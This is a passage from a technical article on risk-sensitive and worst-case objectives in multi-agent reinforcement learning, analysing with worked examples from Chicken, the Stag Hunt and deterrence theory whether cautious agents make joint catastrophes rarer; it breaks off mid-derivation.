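# Risk-sensitive and worst-case objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and whether they prevent joint catastrophes

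## Training objectives, tail risk and the games used to study catastrophe

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the program to favour actions that led to high rewards. Engineers apply the method to self-driving cars, high-frequency trading and teams of robots. Training several agents together is harder than training one alone because each agent is part of the others' environment and its behaviour keeps changing while they learn.

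Most of this work trains each agent to maximise its average reward, which *Team Variance Optimization of n-Player Stochastic Games with Separately Controlled Chains* (2025) traces to that same difficulty. A good average can still hide a rare disaster, so a smaller body of research trains agents on objectives that give bad outcomes extra weight, in the hope of safer behaviour. That hope is reasonable for a single agent facing only chance. It is less clear with several agents, because one may make itself safe by making things worse for the others or for people outside the game.

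### Markov games and expected return

The standard model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and Michael Littman made the framework for multi-agent learning in 1994 (reviewed in Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). A Markov game has a set of players, a set of states, and a set of actions and a reward function for each player. At every step, all players act at once. Their combined actions determine each player's reward and, through a transition rule, the probability of each possible next state.

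A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The return R_i of agent i is the sum of its rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. Since policies and transitions both involve chance, the return is a random quantity, and the usual objective is its mean:

maximise E[R_i]

An agent trained this way is risk-neutral. Its return depends on every agent's policy, so there is usually no single best policy, and theorists look for an equilibrium instead. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy.

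Suppose a policy yields a return of 10 with probability 95% and of -50 with probability 5%. The mean is 0.95 × 10 - 0.05 × 50 = 7, so a risk-neutral agent prefers this gamble to a certain 6, although one episode in twenty ends in ruin. A designer could make the penalty for ruin larger, but Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, objects that hand-tuned penalties are hard to get right and obscure what the agent is optimising. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) also points out that the standard model adds up rewards step by step, and such a sum cannot express an attitude to risk because risk depends on the whole spread of returns.

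### Measures of tail risk

Value-at-risk (VaR), a common tool in finance, marks the edge of the bad tail. At level α it is the smallest return z that satisfies

P(R ≤ z) ≥ α

In the example, VaR at α = 0.1 is 10, because the disaster makes up only half of the worst tenth of outcomes and the boundary of that tenth falls among the good outcomes. VaR would still be 10 if the -50 were -5,000, so it is a poor guide to catastrophe.

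Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes. The worst tenth in the example consists of five percentage points at -50 and five at 10, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is -20. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, define it for smoothly spread returns as the mean of everything at or below VaR. That shortcut fails when outcomes come in lumps: here it would average the entire distribution and give 7. The general formula, which Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, state for costs, becomes for returns

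CVaR_α(R) = max over w of { w - E[max(w - R, 0)] / α }

A smaller α means more caution. Ghaemi's review numbers the levels the other way round, so that its 0.9 corresponds to 0.1.

CVaR also has an equivalent dual form, which explains more about behaviour:

CVaR_α(R) = min over ξ of E[ξR], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

An imagined adversary multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight ξ, choosing the weights to minimise the agent's expected return. The adversary cannot make any outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it really is, and the probabilities must still add up to one. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore acts as if bad outcomes were up to 1/α times as likely as they are.

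| α | Largest multiplier (1/α) | Probability of disaster the agent acts on | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 25% | -5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50% | -20 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 100% | -50 |

With any α below 0.75, the agent would take the certain 6 over the gamble. But the protection against rare catastrophes is limited, because a tiny probability is still tiny after it is multiplied. At α = 0.1, a one-in-a-million disaster is treated as a one-in-100,000 disaster. An event with zero probability in the agent's model stays at zero.

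In games with many steps, the adversary has to divide a limited amount of influence among them. Chow and colleagues proved that maximising CVaR is the same as maximising expected return against an adversary who distorts the transition probabilities. The distortions along any path can multiply to at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, an adversary that makes a bad first step ten times as likely cannot then make a bad second step more likely. Godbout and colleagues turned this result into a training method in which the adversary is a second program that also learns.

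Some algorithms instead apply CVaR at every step, which is more pessimistic. Rigter illustrates the difference with two coin tosses that lead to four equally likely total costs. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the total cost is 3, the average of the two worst costs, 4 and 2. Applying CVaR at each step gives 4, because it counts only the case where both tosses go badly. The step-by-step version is easier to compute and keeps the agent's judgements consistent over time, whereas CVaR of the total cost can require the agent to remember how it reached its current state.

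The entropic risk measure has no cap on the adversary. It charges a price for distortion instead:

Ent_τ(R) = min over p of { E_p[R] + KL(p, P)/τ } = -(1/τ) log E[exp(-τR)]

P stands for the real probabilities, p for the adversary's altered ones, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. As τ approaches zero, the penalty for altering the probabilities becomes prohibitive and the objective approaches the expected return, while as τ grows, it approaches the return of the worst outcome. The running example has an entropic value of about 6.0 at τ = 0.01 and about -20.5 at τ = 0.1.

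That last figure is close to CVaR at α = 0.1, but the two measures diverge as the disaster gets worse. If the loss doubles to -100, CVaR falls to -45 and the entropic value to about -70, because the exponential magnifies large losses more than proportionally. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) uses a related measure, entropic value-at-risk, which is at least as pessimistic as CVaR but no more pessimistic than the worst case.

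The mean-variance objective is older and simpler:

MV_γ(R) = E[R] - γ Var(R)

The variance in the example is 171, so γ = 0.1 gives 7 - 17.1 = -10.1. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) builds its equilibrium concept on this objective, counting only the variance that other players' actions cause. A known flaw of the objective is that unusually good outcomes also raise the variance. At γ = 0.1, an agent would turn down a free ticket that pays 100 or nothing on a coin toss, because the ticket has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so it scores 50 - 250 = -200, while refusing it scores 0. The objective can therefore give a lower score to a policy that does at least as well in every case and better in some.

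Ghaemi and colleagues searched for studies published up to May 2024 that use these measures in games. They assessed 126 articles in full and kept 59 in which at least one agent optimizes something other than expected return. Exponential objectives, which include the entropic measure, were the most common, and most of that work consists of proofs that equilibria exist. CVaR was the second most common and was used mainly in applied work. More than half of the cases come from energy markets, where wind farms place bids, microgrids trade power and electric vehicles schedule their charging. A typical finding is that cautious sellers promise less energy and so run less risk of failing to deliver it.

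These findings concern the seller's own exposure. The review also describes a study by Heidari and colleagues of coupled gas and electricity markets, in which the whole system became more economically vulnerable when market operators used CVaR. This is limited evidence from one model of one market, but it suggests that an agent's caution may not make everyone safer.

### Guarantees against the worst case

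A maximin strategy drops probabilities altogether where the other players are concerned. It solves

max over π_i of min over π_-i of E[R_i]

where π_i is the agent's own policy and π_-i stands for the policies of everyone else. The agent secures the best return it can guarantee whatever the others do, including things that would hurt them badly. It needs no forecast of their behaviour, and it gives up whatever a good forecast would have earned.

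Robust Markov games direct the same pessimism at the environment. Each agent maximises its expected return under the worst transition rule in a set U_i around the best available estimate:

max over π_i of min over P in U_i of E_P[R_i]

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) motivates robust objectives with a constructed game between a fisherman and law enforcement, in which the fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. With a model parameter of 0.051, the equilibrium has no punishments, but with 0.049 he loses the licence. Nobody could estimate such a parameter precisely enough to know which outcome to expect. The robust equilibrium is the same for both values.

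Their sets allow the adversary to move up to a share σ_i of the probability at each step from good next states to bad ones. In the running example, treated as a single step, σ = 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 15% and lowers the value to 1. This is milder than CVaR at α = 0.1, but for very rare events CVaR is milder, because σ adds to a probability while 1/α multiplies it. The robust agent acts as if a one-in-a-million disaster had a probability of about 10%. It can even prepare for events that its model rules out, but it is also heavily cautious everywhere else.

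However, each agent in a robust game prepares for its own worst case. Shi and colleagues describe a robust game with n agents as a game with 2n players, because every agent has its own imaginary adversary. Two agents can therefore prepare for incompatible disasters, and neither has to prepare for the one that would be worst for both together. Theoretical work continues, and *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) presents the first learning algorithms for robust games with very large state spaces whose data requirements do not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

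### Risk from chance and risk from other agents

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, insist on separating environment risk, which comes from the random next state, from policy risk, which comes from the other agents' actions. For a driver, skidding on ice is an environment risk, and another car pulling out is a policy risk. The formulas for the two risks can be identical, but the problems differ because other agents, unlike ice, react to the driver, and the danger they pose changes as they learn.

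Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, apply the entropic measure to policy risk alone. The adversary may now alter only the partners' behaviour, and it pays for each departure from what they actually do:

max over π_i of min over p of { E[R_i when the others play p] + KL(p, π_-i)/τ }

Under strategic risk aversion, an agent optimizes for its partners' actual policies when τ is near zero and plays its maximin strategy when τ is very large.

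An agent can treat risk from the environment differently from risk posed by other agents. Ghaemi and colleagues describe cooperative agents, developed by Son and colleagues, that were risk-neutral about the environment but optimistic about their teammates, and that outperformed rival methods in the video game StarCraft. Optimism about other agents suits a team with one shared goal, but it would be dangerous in a standoff with an opponent.

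An agent also faces risk when it doesn't know what the others want or which policies are available to them. *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2022) applies CVaR to that uncertainty. Gai and Shi take a robust approach to the problem, using uncertainty sets that reflect the combined behaviour of all the other agents.

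### The games

Most arguments about caution and catastrophe use a few two-player games in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff).

In Chicken, each player gains by standing firm if the other yields, but if both stand firm, both get their worst outcome. Slumbers and colleagues give a driving version in which two cars are stuck behind slow tractors and each driver can stay in lane or overtake. If both overtake, they block the road, and the payoff of -50 represents long delays. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

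| | Other stays | Other overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5, 5 | 0, 20 |
| Overtake | 20, 0 | -50, -50 |

A risk-neutral driver overtakes as long as the other overtakes with a probability below 3/13, or about 23%. This threshold is the driver's critical risk, meaning the highest probability of the opponent standing firm at which a player will still stand firm. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each overtakes with this probability, and they block the road in about 5% of encounters. In the two other equilibria, one driver always overtakes and the other always stays. These avoid blocking the road and produce the highest total payoff, 20 compared with 10 when both stay, but one driver gets all of it.

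If the other driver almost always stays and overtakes only 1% of the time, perhaps by mistake, overtaking has by far the higher mean. Slumbers and colleagues calculate a variance of 47.6 for overtaking and 0.32 for staying, so a mean-variance driver stays in lane once γ exceeds about 0.32. A driver who maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 still overtakes. This driver acts as if the other overtook 10% of the time, well below the 23% at which staying becomes the better choice, and would stay only if α were below about 0.043. Two risk-averse objectives can therefore lead to opposite actions in the same situation.

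In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by cooperating if its partner also cooperates, but is worse off than if it had defected when the partner does not. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) describes two players who can hunt a stag together or forage for plants, where a lone hunter risks being mauled. In the simplest version, foraging gives the same reward whatever the other player does. Cooperation is harder to achieve in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

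A bargaining problem consists of a set of possible agreements and a disagreement outcome, which is what each party receives if the talks fail. In a simple case, two parties divide 10 units. If both are willing to settle, they split the sum evenly. If only one holds out, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both hold out, the talks fail and both get nothing. This is a mild form of Chicken, and it becomes severe when failure means a war or a ruinous strike.

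| Game | Both cooperate | One defects (cooperator, defector) | Both defect | Order of payoffs | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken (overtaking) | 5, 5 | 0, 20 | -50, -50 | T > R > S > P | Cooperate (stay) |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 3 | R > T ≥ P > S | Defect (forage) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | T > R > P > S | Defect |
| Bargaining | 5, 5 | 3, 7 | 0, 0 | T > R > S > P | Cooperate (settle) |

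The last column shows why a general verdict on caution is unlikely. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) sorts the games by the motive for defecting, which is greed in Chicken, fear in the Stag Hunt and both in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures greed as T - R and fear as P - S. Defecting is the safest action when fear is positive, so a very cautious player defects in the Stag Hunt but cooperates in Chicken, where fear is negative.

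Agents in a Markov game choose long sequences of actions, so the game does not come with a four-cell payoff table. The 2017 paper builds one by training cooperative and defecting policies, playing them against each other and recording their average returns. Both environments it examined turned out to be Prisoner's Dilemmas.

### Own risk and joint risk

A joint catastrophe is an outcome disastrous for several parties at once, including any who are not players. A payoff table covers only the players, so it omits the drivers queuing behind two cars that block the road and anyone living near a war that two negotiators failed to prevent. Almost all the objectives above are own-tail objectives, which depend only on the bad tail of the agent's own return, as in CVaR_α(R_i). A joint-tail objective applies the same measure to the total harm to everyone affected. Eriksson and colleagues compute CVaR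 for each player separately and for the two players' average, but that average still leaves out bystanders.

A driver who stays in lane out of caution prevents the blockage and leaves the other driver free to collect 20. A driver who buys a heavier car also improves their own worst case, but collisions are no rarer and do more harm to the other party. The second case is risk shifting, in which one party lowers its tail risk by raising that of a co-player or an outsider. An own-tail objective rewards both drivers for their caution, so evidence that risk-averse agents do better by their own measure is not enough. Assessing any result also requires knowing whether the joint catastrophe becomes rarer and who bears the remaining risk.

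## Theory: cautious agents in games where mutual escalation is the worst outcome

In the overtaking game of Slumbers and colleagues, the joint catastrophe is a blocked road, which happens when both drivers overtake. Each driver gets 5 if both stay and -50 if both overtake. If only one overtakes, that driver gets 20 and the other gets 0. These payoffs are enough to calculate how often the road is blocked under each objective.

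### Solving the overtaking game

Let q be the probability that the other driver overtakes. Staying is worth 5 - 5q on average and overtaking is worth 20 - 70q. A risk-neutral driver is indifferent when

5 - 5q = 20 - 70q, so q = 15/65 = 3/13

The neutral driver's critical risk is 3/13. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver overtakes with this probability, so if they choose independently, both overtake and block the road in 9/169 of encounters, or 5.3%.

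The other two equilibria, in which the same driver always gives way, are pure, meaning that nobody randomises. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) describes the same pattern in a crisis between two countries, where war never occurs in the pure equilibria because one side submits. Mutual escalation is a danger in the mixed equilibrium, which *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) describes as evolutionarily stable. In a large population of drivers who meet at random, overtaking has a higher expected payoff than staying when fewer than 3/13 of drivers overtake and a lower one when more do, so the share drifts back to 3/13.

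Now let both drivers maximise CVaR at level α. If q is smaller than α, each acts as if the other overtook with probability q/α, so the calculation is the same as before with q/α in place of q:

5 - 5q/α = 20 - 70q/α, so q = 3α/13

Both drivers then overtake in 9α²/169 of encounters. At α = 0.1, each driver overtakes 2.3% of the time and the road blocks in about 0.05% of encounters. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 divides each driver's probability of overtaking by 10 and the probability of catastrophe by 100, because the road blocks only when both drivers overtake.

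Maximin drivers never block the road because both always stay. Staying guarantees each driver at least 0, and any chance of overtaking lowers that guarantee. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, since either driver could earn 20 by overtaking while the other stays.

For the entropic measure, the point of indifference satisfies

q/(1 - q) = (e^(-5τ) - e^(-20τ)) / (e^(50τ) - 1)

Comparing the scores of the two actions also solves the game for mean-variance drivers. Robust drivers who distrust only their model of the environment play exactly like risk-neutral ones, because this game has no chance events for an adversary to distort.

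| Objective of both drivers | Each overtakes | Both overtake | Average return per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return, or robust to the environment only | 23.1% | 5.3% | 3.85 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 11.5% | 1.3% | 5.29 |
| CVaR, α = 1/3 | 7.7% | 0.59% | 5.38 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.053% | 5.20 |
| Entropic, τ = 0.01 | 17.0% | 2.9% | 4.83 |
| Entropic, τ = 0.1 | 0.32% | 0.001% | 5.03 |
| Mean-variance, γ = 0.1 | 2.8% | 0.077% | 5.23 |
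| Maximin | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |

The last column shows that when both drivers are cautious, both do better even on average payoff, the risk-neutral measure, because each gains more from the other's restraint than it loses through its own. The average peaks at α = 1/3, where each driver overtakes with probability 1/13. Sasidevan and Sinha's formula for a "co-action equilibrium" gives the same probability. In this equilibrium, each player assumes that an equally rational opponent in the same position will pick the same probability, and chooses the one that is best for both. With other payoffs, a different α would match the co-action equilibrium.

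### Why cautious players dislike randomising

The CVaR rows of the table have a problem. At α = 0.1, if the other driver overtakes with the equilibrium probability of 2.3%, staying and overtaking both have a CVaR of 3.85. A risk-neutral driver who valued the two actions equally would be willing to toss a coin between them, but a CVaR driver would not. With a fair coin, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of 1.15 percentage points at -50, another 1.15 at 0 and 7.7 at 5, so the CVaR falls to -1.9.

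The coin toss is worse than either action because it combines the overtaker's disasters with the stayer's modest rewards. A driver who always overtakes has the same kind of disasters in its tail, but the rest of that tail consists of 20s. In general, the CVaR of a mixture is never higher than the average of the CVaRs of its parts, so mixing never improves on the better action and usually does worse. In the overtaking game it does worse at every α below 1. A CVaR driver therefore won't play the mixed strategy that the symmetric equilibrium requires, so strictly speaking that equilibrium doesn't exist.

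Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, show how common the problem is. They call a valuation strictly convex if a player always values a mixture of two different gambles at less than the average of their separate values. A player with such a valuation never randomises in equilibrium, except in degenerate games where its choice doesn't affect the spread of its payoffs. Their examples include mean-variance but not CVaR. Because CVaR isn't strictly convex in every game, their theorem alone doesn't settle the CVaR case.

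Chicken still has its two pure equilibria, but many games have no pure equilibrium. Fiat and Papadimitriou use an example by Crawford in which the row player wins 1 if the choices are up and left, r if they are down and right, and nothing otherwise. The column player loses whatever the row player wins. The column player therefore wants to switch whenever the row player wins, and the row player wants to switch otherwise. Expectation maximisers reach an equilibrium by randomising. Mean-variance players won't, so the game has no equilibrium unless r equals 1. About 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium and would leave such players in what Fiat and Papadimitriou call "constant flux". Deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it quickly for all large games.

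These cases are not rare, and a small change in the payoffs would not fix them. Brautbar, Kearns and Syed (2010), in *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts*, proved that a two-player game with randomly drawn payoffs has, with probability one, no equilibrium in which a mean-variance player randomises. Dulleck and Löffler (2021), in *μσ Games*, give an exact condition for such an equilibrium in games with two actions each. The sum of a player's payoffs across its own two actions must be the same whatever the other player does. In the overtaking game, that sum is 25 if the other driver stays and -50 if the other driver overtakes, so the game is far from meeting the condition.

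The entropic measure avoids this problem. Ranking gambles by it is the same as ranking them by the expected value of -exp(-τR), so an entropic player is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser and is indifferent to randomising between equally good actions. Slumbers and colleagues also prove that their mean-variance equilibrium always exists. Their result is compatible with Fiat and Papadimitriou's because the two papers define risk differently. Slumbers and colleagues first average a player's payoff over its own randomisation, then measure how much that average varies with the opponent's action. Mixing then becomes a form of diversification, like holding two shares instead of one. At γ = 0.1, drivers in the symmetric version of this equilibrium would overtake about 8% of the time, compared with 2.8% in the table, and would block the road about eight times as often.

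An agent's behaviour also depends on when it assesses its risk. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) showed that the conditions for an equilibrium depend on whether players see themselves as moving first or second. A CVaR agent that assesses its risk after its own coin toss faces one of two equally good gambles and does not object to the toss, whereas one that includes the toss in its calculation does. Two training algorithms described as maximising CVaR could therefore differ in when they assess risk. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) studies players who revise their attitude to risk after receiving private information, and whose preferences come from the family of coherent risk measures, which includes CVaR.

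Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, keeps the probabilities but treats them as beliefs. In his "equilibrium in beliefs", each player may choose one definite action, and the probabilities describe what the other player expects. Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game with continuous preferences. The 2.3% then means that each driver thinks there is a 2.3% chance that the other will overtake. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* extends an earlier result to such players. The result describes what players must know about each other for their beliefs to form an equilibrium, including that the other is rational by its own standard. These conditions are demanding for two programs from different developers. Interpreting the 2.3% as a share of a population requires less. In that case, 2.3% of drivers always overtake, the rest never do,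 and drivers meet at random.

Brautbar and colleagues suggest having a third party randomize instead of the players. For example, a traffic light could tell one driver to go and the other to wait, with equal chances. The driver told to wait knows that the other is going, and prefers the 0 from waiting to the -50 from going. The driver told to go prefers the 20 from going to the 5 from waiting. Neither faces any uncertainty once the light has changed, so risk-neutral and CVaR drivers both obey. If the drivers can agree on such a signal, the road never blocks and each averages 10, about twice what any degree of caution in the table achieves.

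### One cautious driver against a neutral one

Cautious agents will often meet agents that aren't cautious. Suppose one driver uses CVaR at α = 0.1 and the other is risk-neutral. In a mixed equilibrium, each driver overtakes with the probability that makes the other indifferent between overtaking and not overtaking. The cautious driver therefore overtakes 23% of the time and the neutral driver only 2.3%. The cautious driver's average return rises from 3.85 to 8.

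*The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games* (Engelmann and Steiner, 2006) proved a general version for players with ordinary risk-averse utility functions. If a player prefers the same opponent action whatever it does itself, as every driver here prefers the other to stay, its average payoff in the mixed equilibrium rises with its risk aversion. This is because the opponent has to choose that preferred action more often to keep the player willing to take the riskier of its own actions. The paper contrasts this with bargaining, where risk aversion normally weakens a player's position.

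The mathematics is right, but it is hard to see why anyone would behave this way. The neutral driver is indifferent between its options in equilibrium, so it gains nothing by yielding more often. It does so only because the equilibrium requires its opponent to be indifferent too. A learning agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score, not to keep its opponent indifferent.

Fictitious play is a simple model of such learning, and Slumbers and colleagues use a version of it to compute their equilibrium. Each player records how often the other has taken each action and plays the best response to that record. Suppose both drivers start as if they remembered 100 encounters in which the other overtook once. Their 1% estimates are below both drivers' thresholds, so both pull out and block the road. After two blockages, each driver estimates a 3/102, or 2.9%, chance that the other will overtake.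 This is above the cautious driver's threshold of 2.3%, so it stays in lane, but far below the neutral driver's threshold of 23%, so that driver keeps overtaking. From then on, the cautious driver's estimate rises and the neutral driver's falls, so neither changes its choice. The neutral driver gets 20 every time and the cautious driver gets 0.

This is close to the opposite of the mixed equilibrium. The road is never blocked again, as a designer worried about catastrophe would want, but the whole loss falls on the cautious driver. It ends up with less than the 3.85 it would have averaged as one of two neutral drivers. The result depends on the starting point. The roles would reverse if the cautious driver started with a long record of the neutral one staying, and the neutral driver with a long record of the cautious one overtaking.

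Two identical learners do much worse than two independent ones. Starting from the same memories, two neutral drivers would make the same choice in every encounter. They would block the road 29 times before both held back for the first time, and in the long run they would block it 23% of the time, compared with 5.3% for drivers who choose independently. Two identical CVaR drivers at α = 0.1 would block it 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.05% for independent ones. CVaR therefore reduces blockages only tenfold for copies of the same program with the same history, rather than the hundredfold shown in the table for independent drivers.

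### Critical risk and deterrence

*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* treats Chicken as the natural model of deterrence. With the standard payoff letters, a neutral player's critical risk in Chicken is

(T - R) / ((T - R) + (S - P))

The numerator is the gain from standing firm against an opponent who yields. The denominator is that gain plus the loss from standing firm against an opponent who doesn't. Maximising CVaR multiplies the expression by α, so the critical risk falls from 23% to 2.3% at α = 0.1. As the prize T grows without limit, a neutral player's critical risk approaches 100%, but a CVaR player's never exceeds α. However large the prize, a player with α = 0.1 gives way to any opponent who seems more than 10% likely to stand firm. An opponent who knew this could win easily by appearing just over 10% likely to do so.

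Such an opponent still has to make the threat believable. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes this problem in a game where a victim resists or complies and a threatener then punishes or accepts. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so the threat is initially implausible. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", which nobody would believe. Rocking the boat is more persuasive because it creates a small risk of drowning that neither person fully controls and that ends when the other person starts rowing.

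Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance, and he defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating such a risk. He describes the brink as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where a player may fall despite its best efforts and drag the other along. The chance can come from false alarms, misread intentions or subordinates who act on their own. McDermott and co-authors add leaders' emotions, which they think standard deterrence theory leaves out.

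In the 1980s, Barry Nalebuff and Robert Powell turned the idea into formal models. Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* describes a nuclear crisis as a sequence of moves between two states with incomplete information, and gives critical risk a firmer basis in game theory. It also casts doubt on the common claim that the more resolute state wins. If each state knows only its own resolve, the more resolute one may back down because it overestimates the other's resolve. By the same reasoning, a cautious agent doesn't have to lose every crisis if its opponents can't tell it is cautious.

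Cautious agents can also fail to back down in a long crisis if they keep recalculating the risk. Suppose a standoff carries a 1% risk of disaster each week, and an agent will accept a total risk up to its critical risk. Planning in advance, a neutral agent would hold out for 26 weeks and an agent with α = 0.1 for two. But an agent that recalculates every week, and expects the other side to give in that week, finds a risk of only 1% each time and never stops. Schelling makes a related point about people, that surviving one crisis is no more evidence that the next is safe than surviving one round of Russian roulette is.

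An agent can also win by commitment, which Schelling treats as a way of moving first. If a driver visibly locks its steering into the overtaking path, the other driver's best response is to stay, under every objective in the table. An agent with a lot to lose can still deter another if the other believes its threat. In an example from Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, reproduced in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, a pedestrian steps in front of a lorry and wins because the driver believes the threat, even though the pedestrian has far more to lose.

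But both drivers may commit at once. A risk-neutral driver will commit if the chance of this is below roughly 23% to 29%, depending on what it expects to earn otherwise. A driver with α = 0.1 will commit only if the chance is below about 2% to 3%. Cautious agents are therefore less likely to enter a race to commit, but they will still do so when they are confident of being first. Whether agents learn to commit in this way is a question for experiments.

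### Does visible caution invite challenges?

Critics of cautious agents argue that an agent known to back down can't deter anyone, so it will face more challenges and more crises. In the overtaking game, a cautious driver clearly does face more challenges. A neutral driver who recognises a cautious one can gain 20 without risk by overtaking, and should do so every time. But the cautious driver always gives way, so these challenges don't block the road.

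The result is less reassuring when drivers can't recognise each other. Suppose half the drivers in a large population are cautious, with α = 0.1, and half are neutral. The cautious drivers always stay, because the overall share of overtakers is far above 2.3%. Neutral drivers then meet fewer overtakers, so they overtake more, up to 46% of the time, which brings the overall share back to 3/13. The road still blocks in 5.3% of all encounters, exactly as if nobody were cautious, although now only neutral drivers are involved. Neutral drivers fully offset the others' caution until more than 10/13 (77%) of drivers are cautious.

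| Half the drivers cautious | Road blocks | Average return, neutral | Average return, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers can't recognise each other | 5.3% | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Drivers recognise each other | 1.3% | 11.9 | 2.6 |

The second row assumes that neutral drivers always overtake when they meet cautious ones and that drivers of the same type play their symmetric equilibrium. Making caution visible removes three quarters of the blockages, so it helps prevent catastrophe. The cautious drivers are worse off as a result, and whether they would survive in competition with neutral ones is a separate question.

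Defenders of caution reply that it makes each crisis less dangerous, because a cautious agent gives way at a small risk. To test this, suppose both drivers stay and get 5, and then one demands the road. If the other refuses, both face a probability π of getting -50 and otherwise keep their 5. A neutral target gives in when π exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%, and a cautious one when it exceeds 0.91%. These thresholds are lower than the critical risks of 23% and 2.3% because the target can only keep 5 by refusing, not win 20.

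The challenger has to run some of that risk too. In Schelling's example, a driver speeds up to frighten an armed hitchhiker into throwing away his gun, but the car may crash before the hitchhiker complies. If half the threatened risk comes before the target gives in, a neutral challenger, who stands to gain 15, will accept a risk of up to 21%, and a cautious one up to 2.1%.

| Challenger | Target | Threat needed | Risk before the target complies | Worth making? |
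|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 9.1% | 4.5% | Yes |
| Neutral | Cautious | 0.91% | 0.45% | Yes |
| Cautious | Neutral | 9.1% | 4.5% | No |
| Cautious | Cautious | 0.91% | 0.45% | Yes |

On these numbers, the defenders are right that a crisis with a cautious target is a tenth as dangerous as one with a neutral target, but the critics are right that a cautious target is worth challenging over much smaller prizes. If the target's loss from complying stays at 5, a neutral challenger needs to gain at least 2.6 to make a threat against a neutral target worthwhile, but only 0.25 against a cautious one. Caution reduces the total risk unless it makes crises more than ten times as frequent. Repetition could make crises more frequent, since every concession may encourage the next demand, although *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the signals people send by giving in or resisting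 can either encourage or discourage further demands.

Theory doesn't settle in general whether caution prevents mutual escalation. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) found that the probability of conflict in their bargaining game can rise or fall as the losses from conflict grow. A cautious agent behaves somewhat like one that loses more from conflict, so it would be surprising if more caution always meant fewer conflicts.

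The defenders' reply also assumes that a challenger can choose a small risk and keep it small. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We Haven't Got But One More Day*, argue that both sides lost control of the risk during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In their model, a game of Chicken played over thirteen days, the probability of nuclear war reached as much as 60%. They chose the model's parameters from historical accounts, so the figure is better evidence that both sides can lose control of the risk than of how likely war was. If the mildest possible threat carries a 10% risk, neutral and cautious targets both give in to it, and a neutral challenger exposes everyone to the same danger whichever target it faces. The target's caution then makes the crisis no safer, and only a cautious challenger would prevent the crisis.

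## Theory: expecting the worst of a partner

In the overtaking game, a driver who fears the other driver stays in lane, which helps keep the road clear. In the Stag Hunt, however, the safe action is to abandon the partner, so two agents who each expect the worst can cause the hunt to fail.

### How sure a cautious agent has to be

Take a Stag Hunt in which two hunters get 5 each if both go after the stag. A hunter who catches hares gets 2 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets -5. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. A risk-neutral hunter cooperates when

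5p - 5(1 - p) ≥ 2, so p ≥ 0.7

As with critical risk in Chicken, maximising CVaR at level α multiplies the doubt a hunter can tolerate by α, so a CVaR hunter cooperates when

p ≥ 1 - 0.3α

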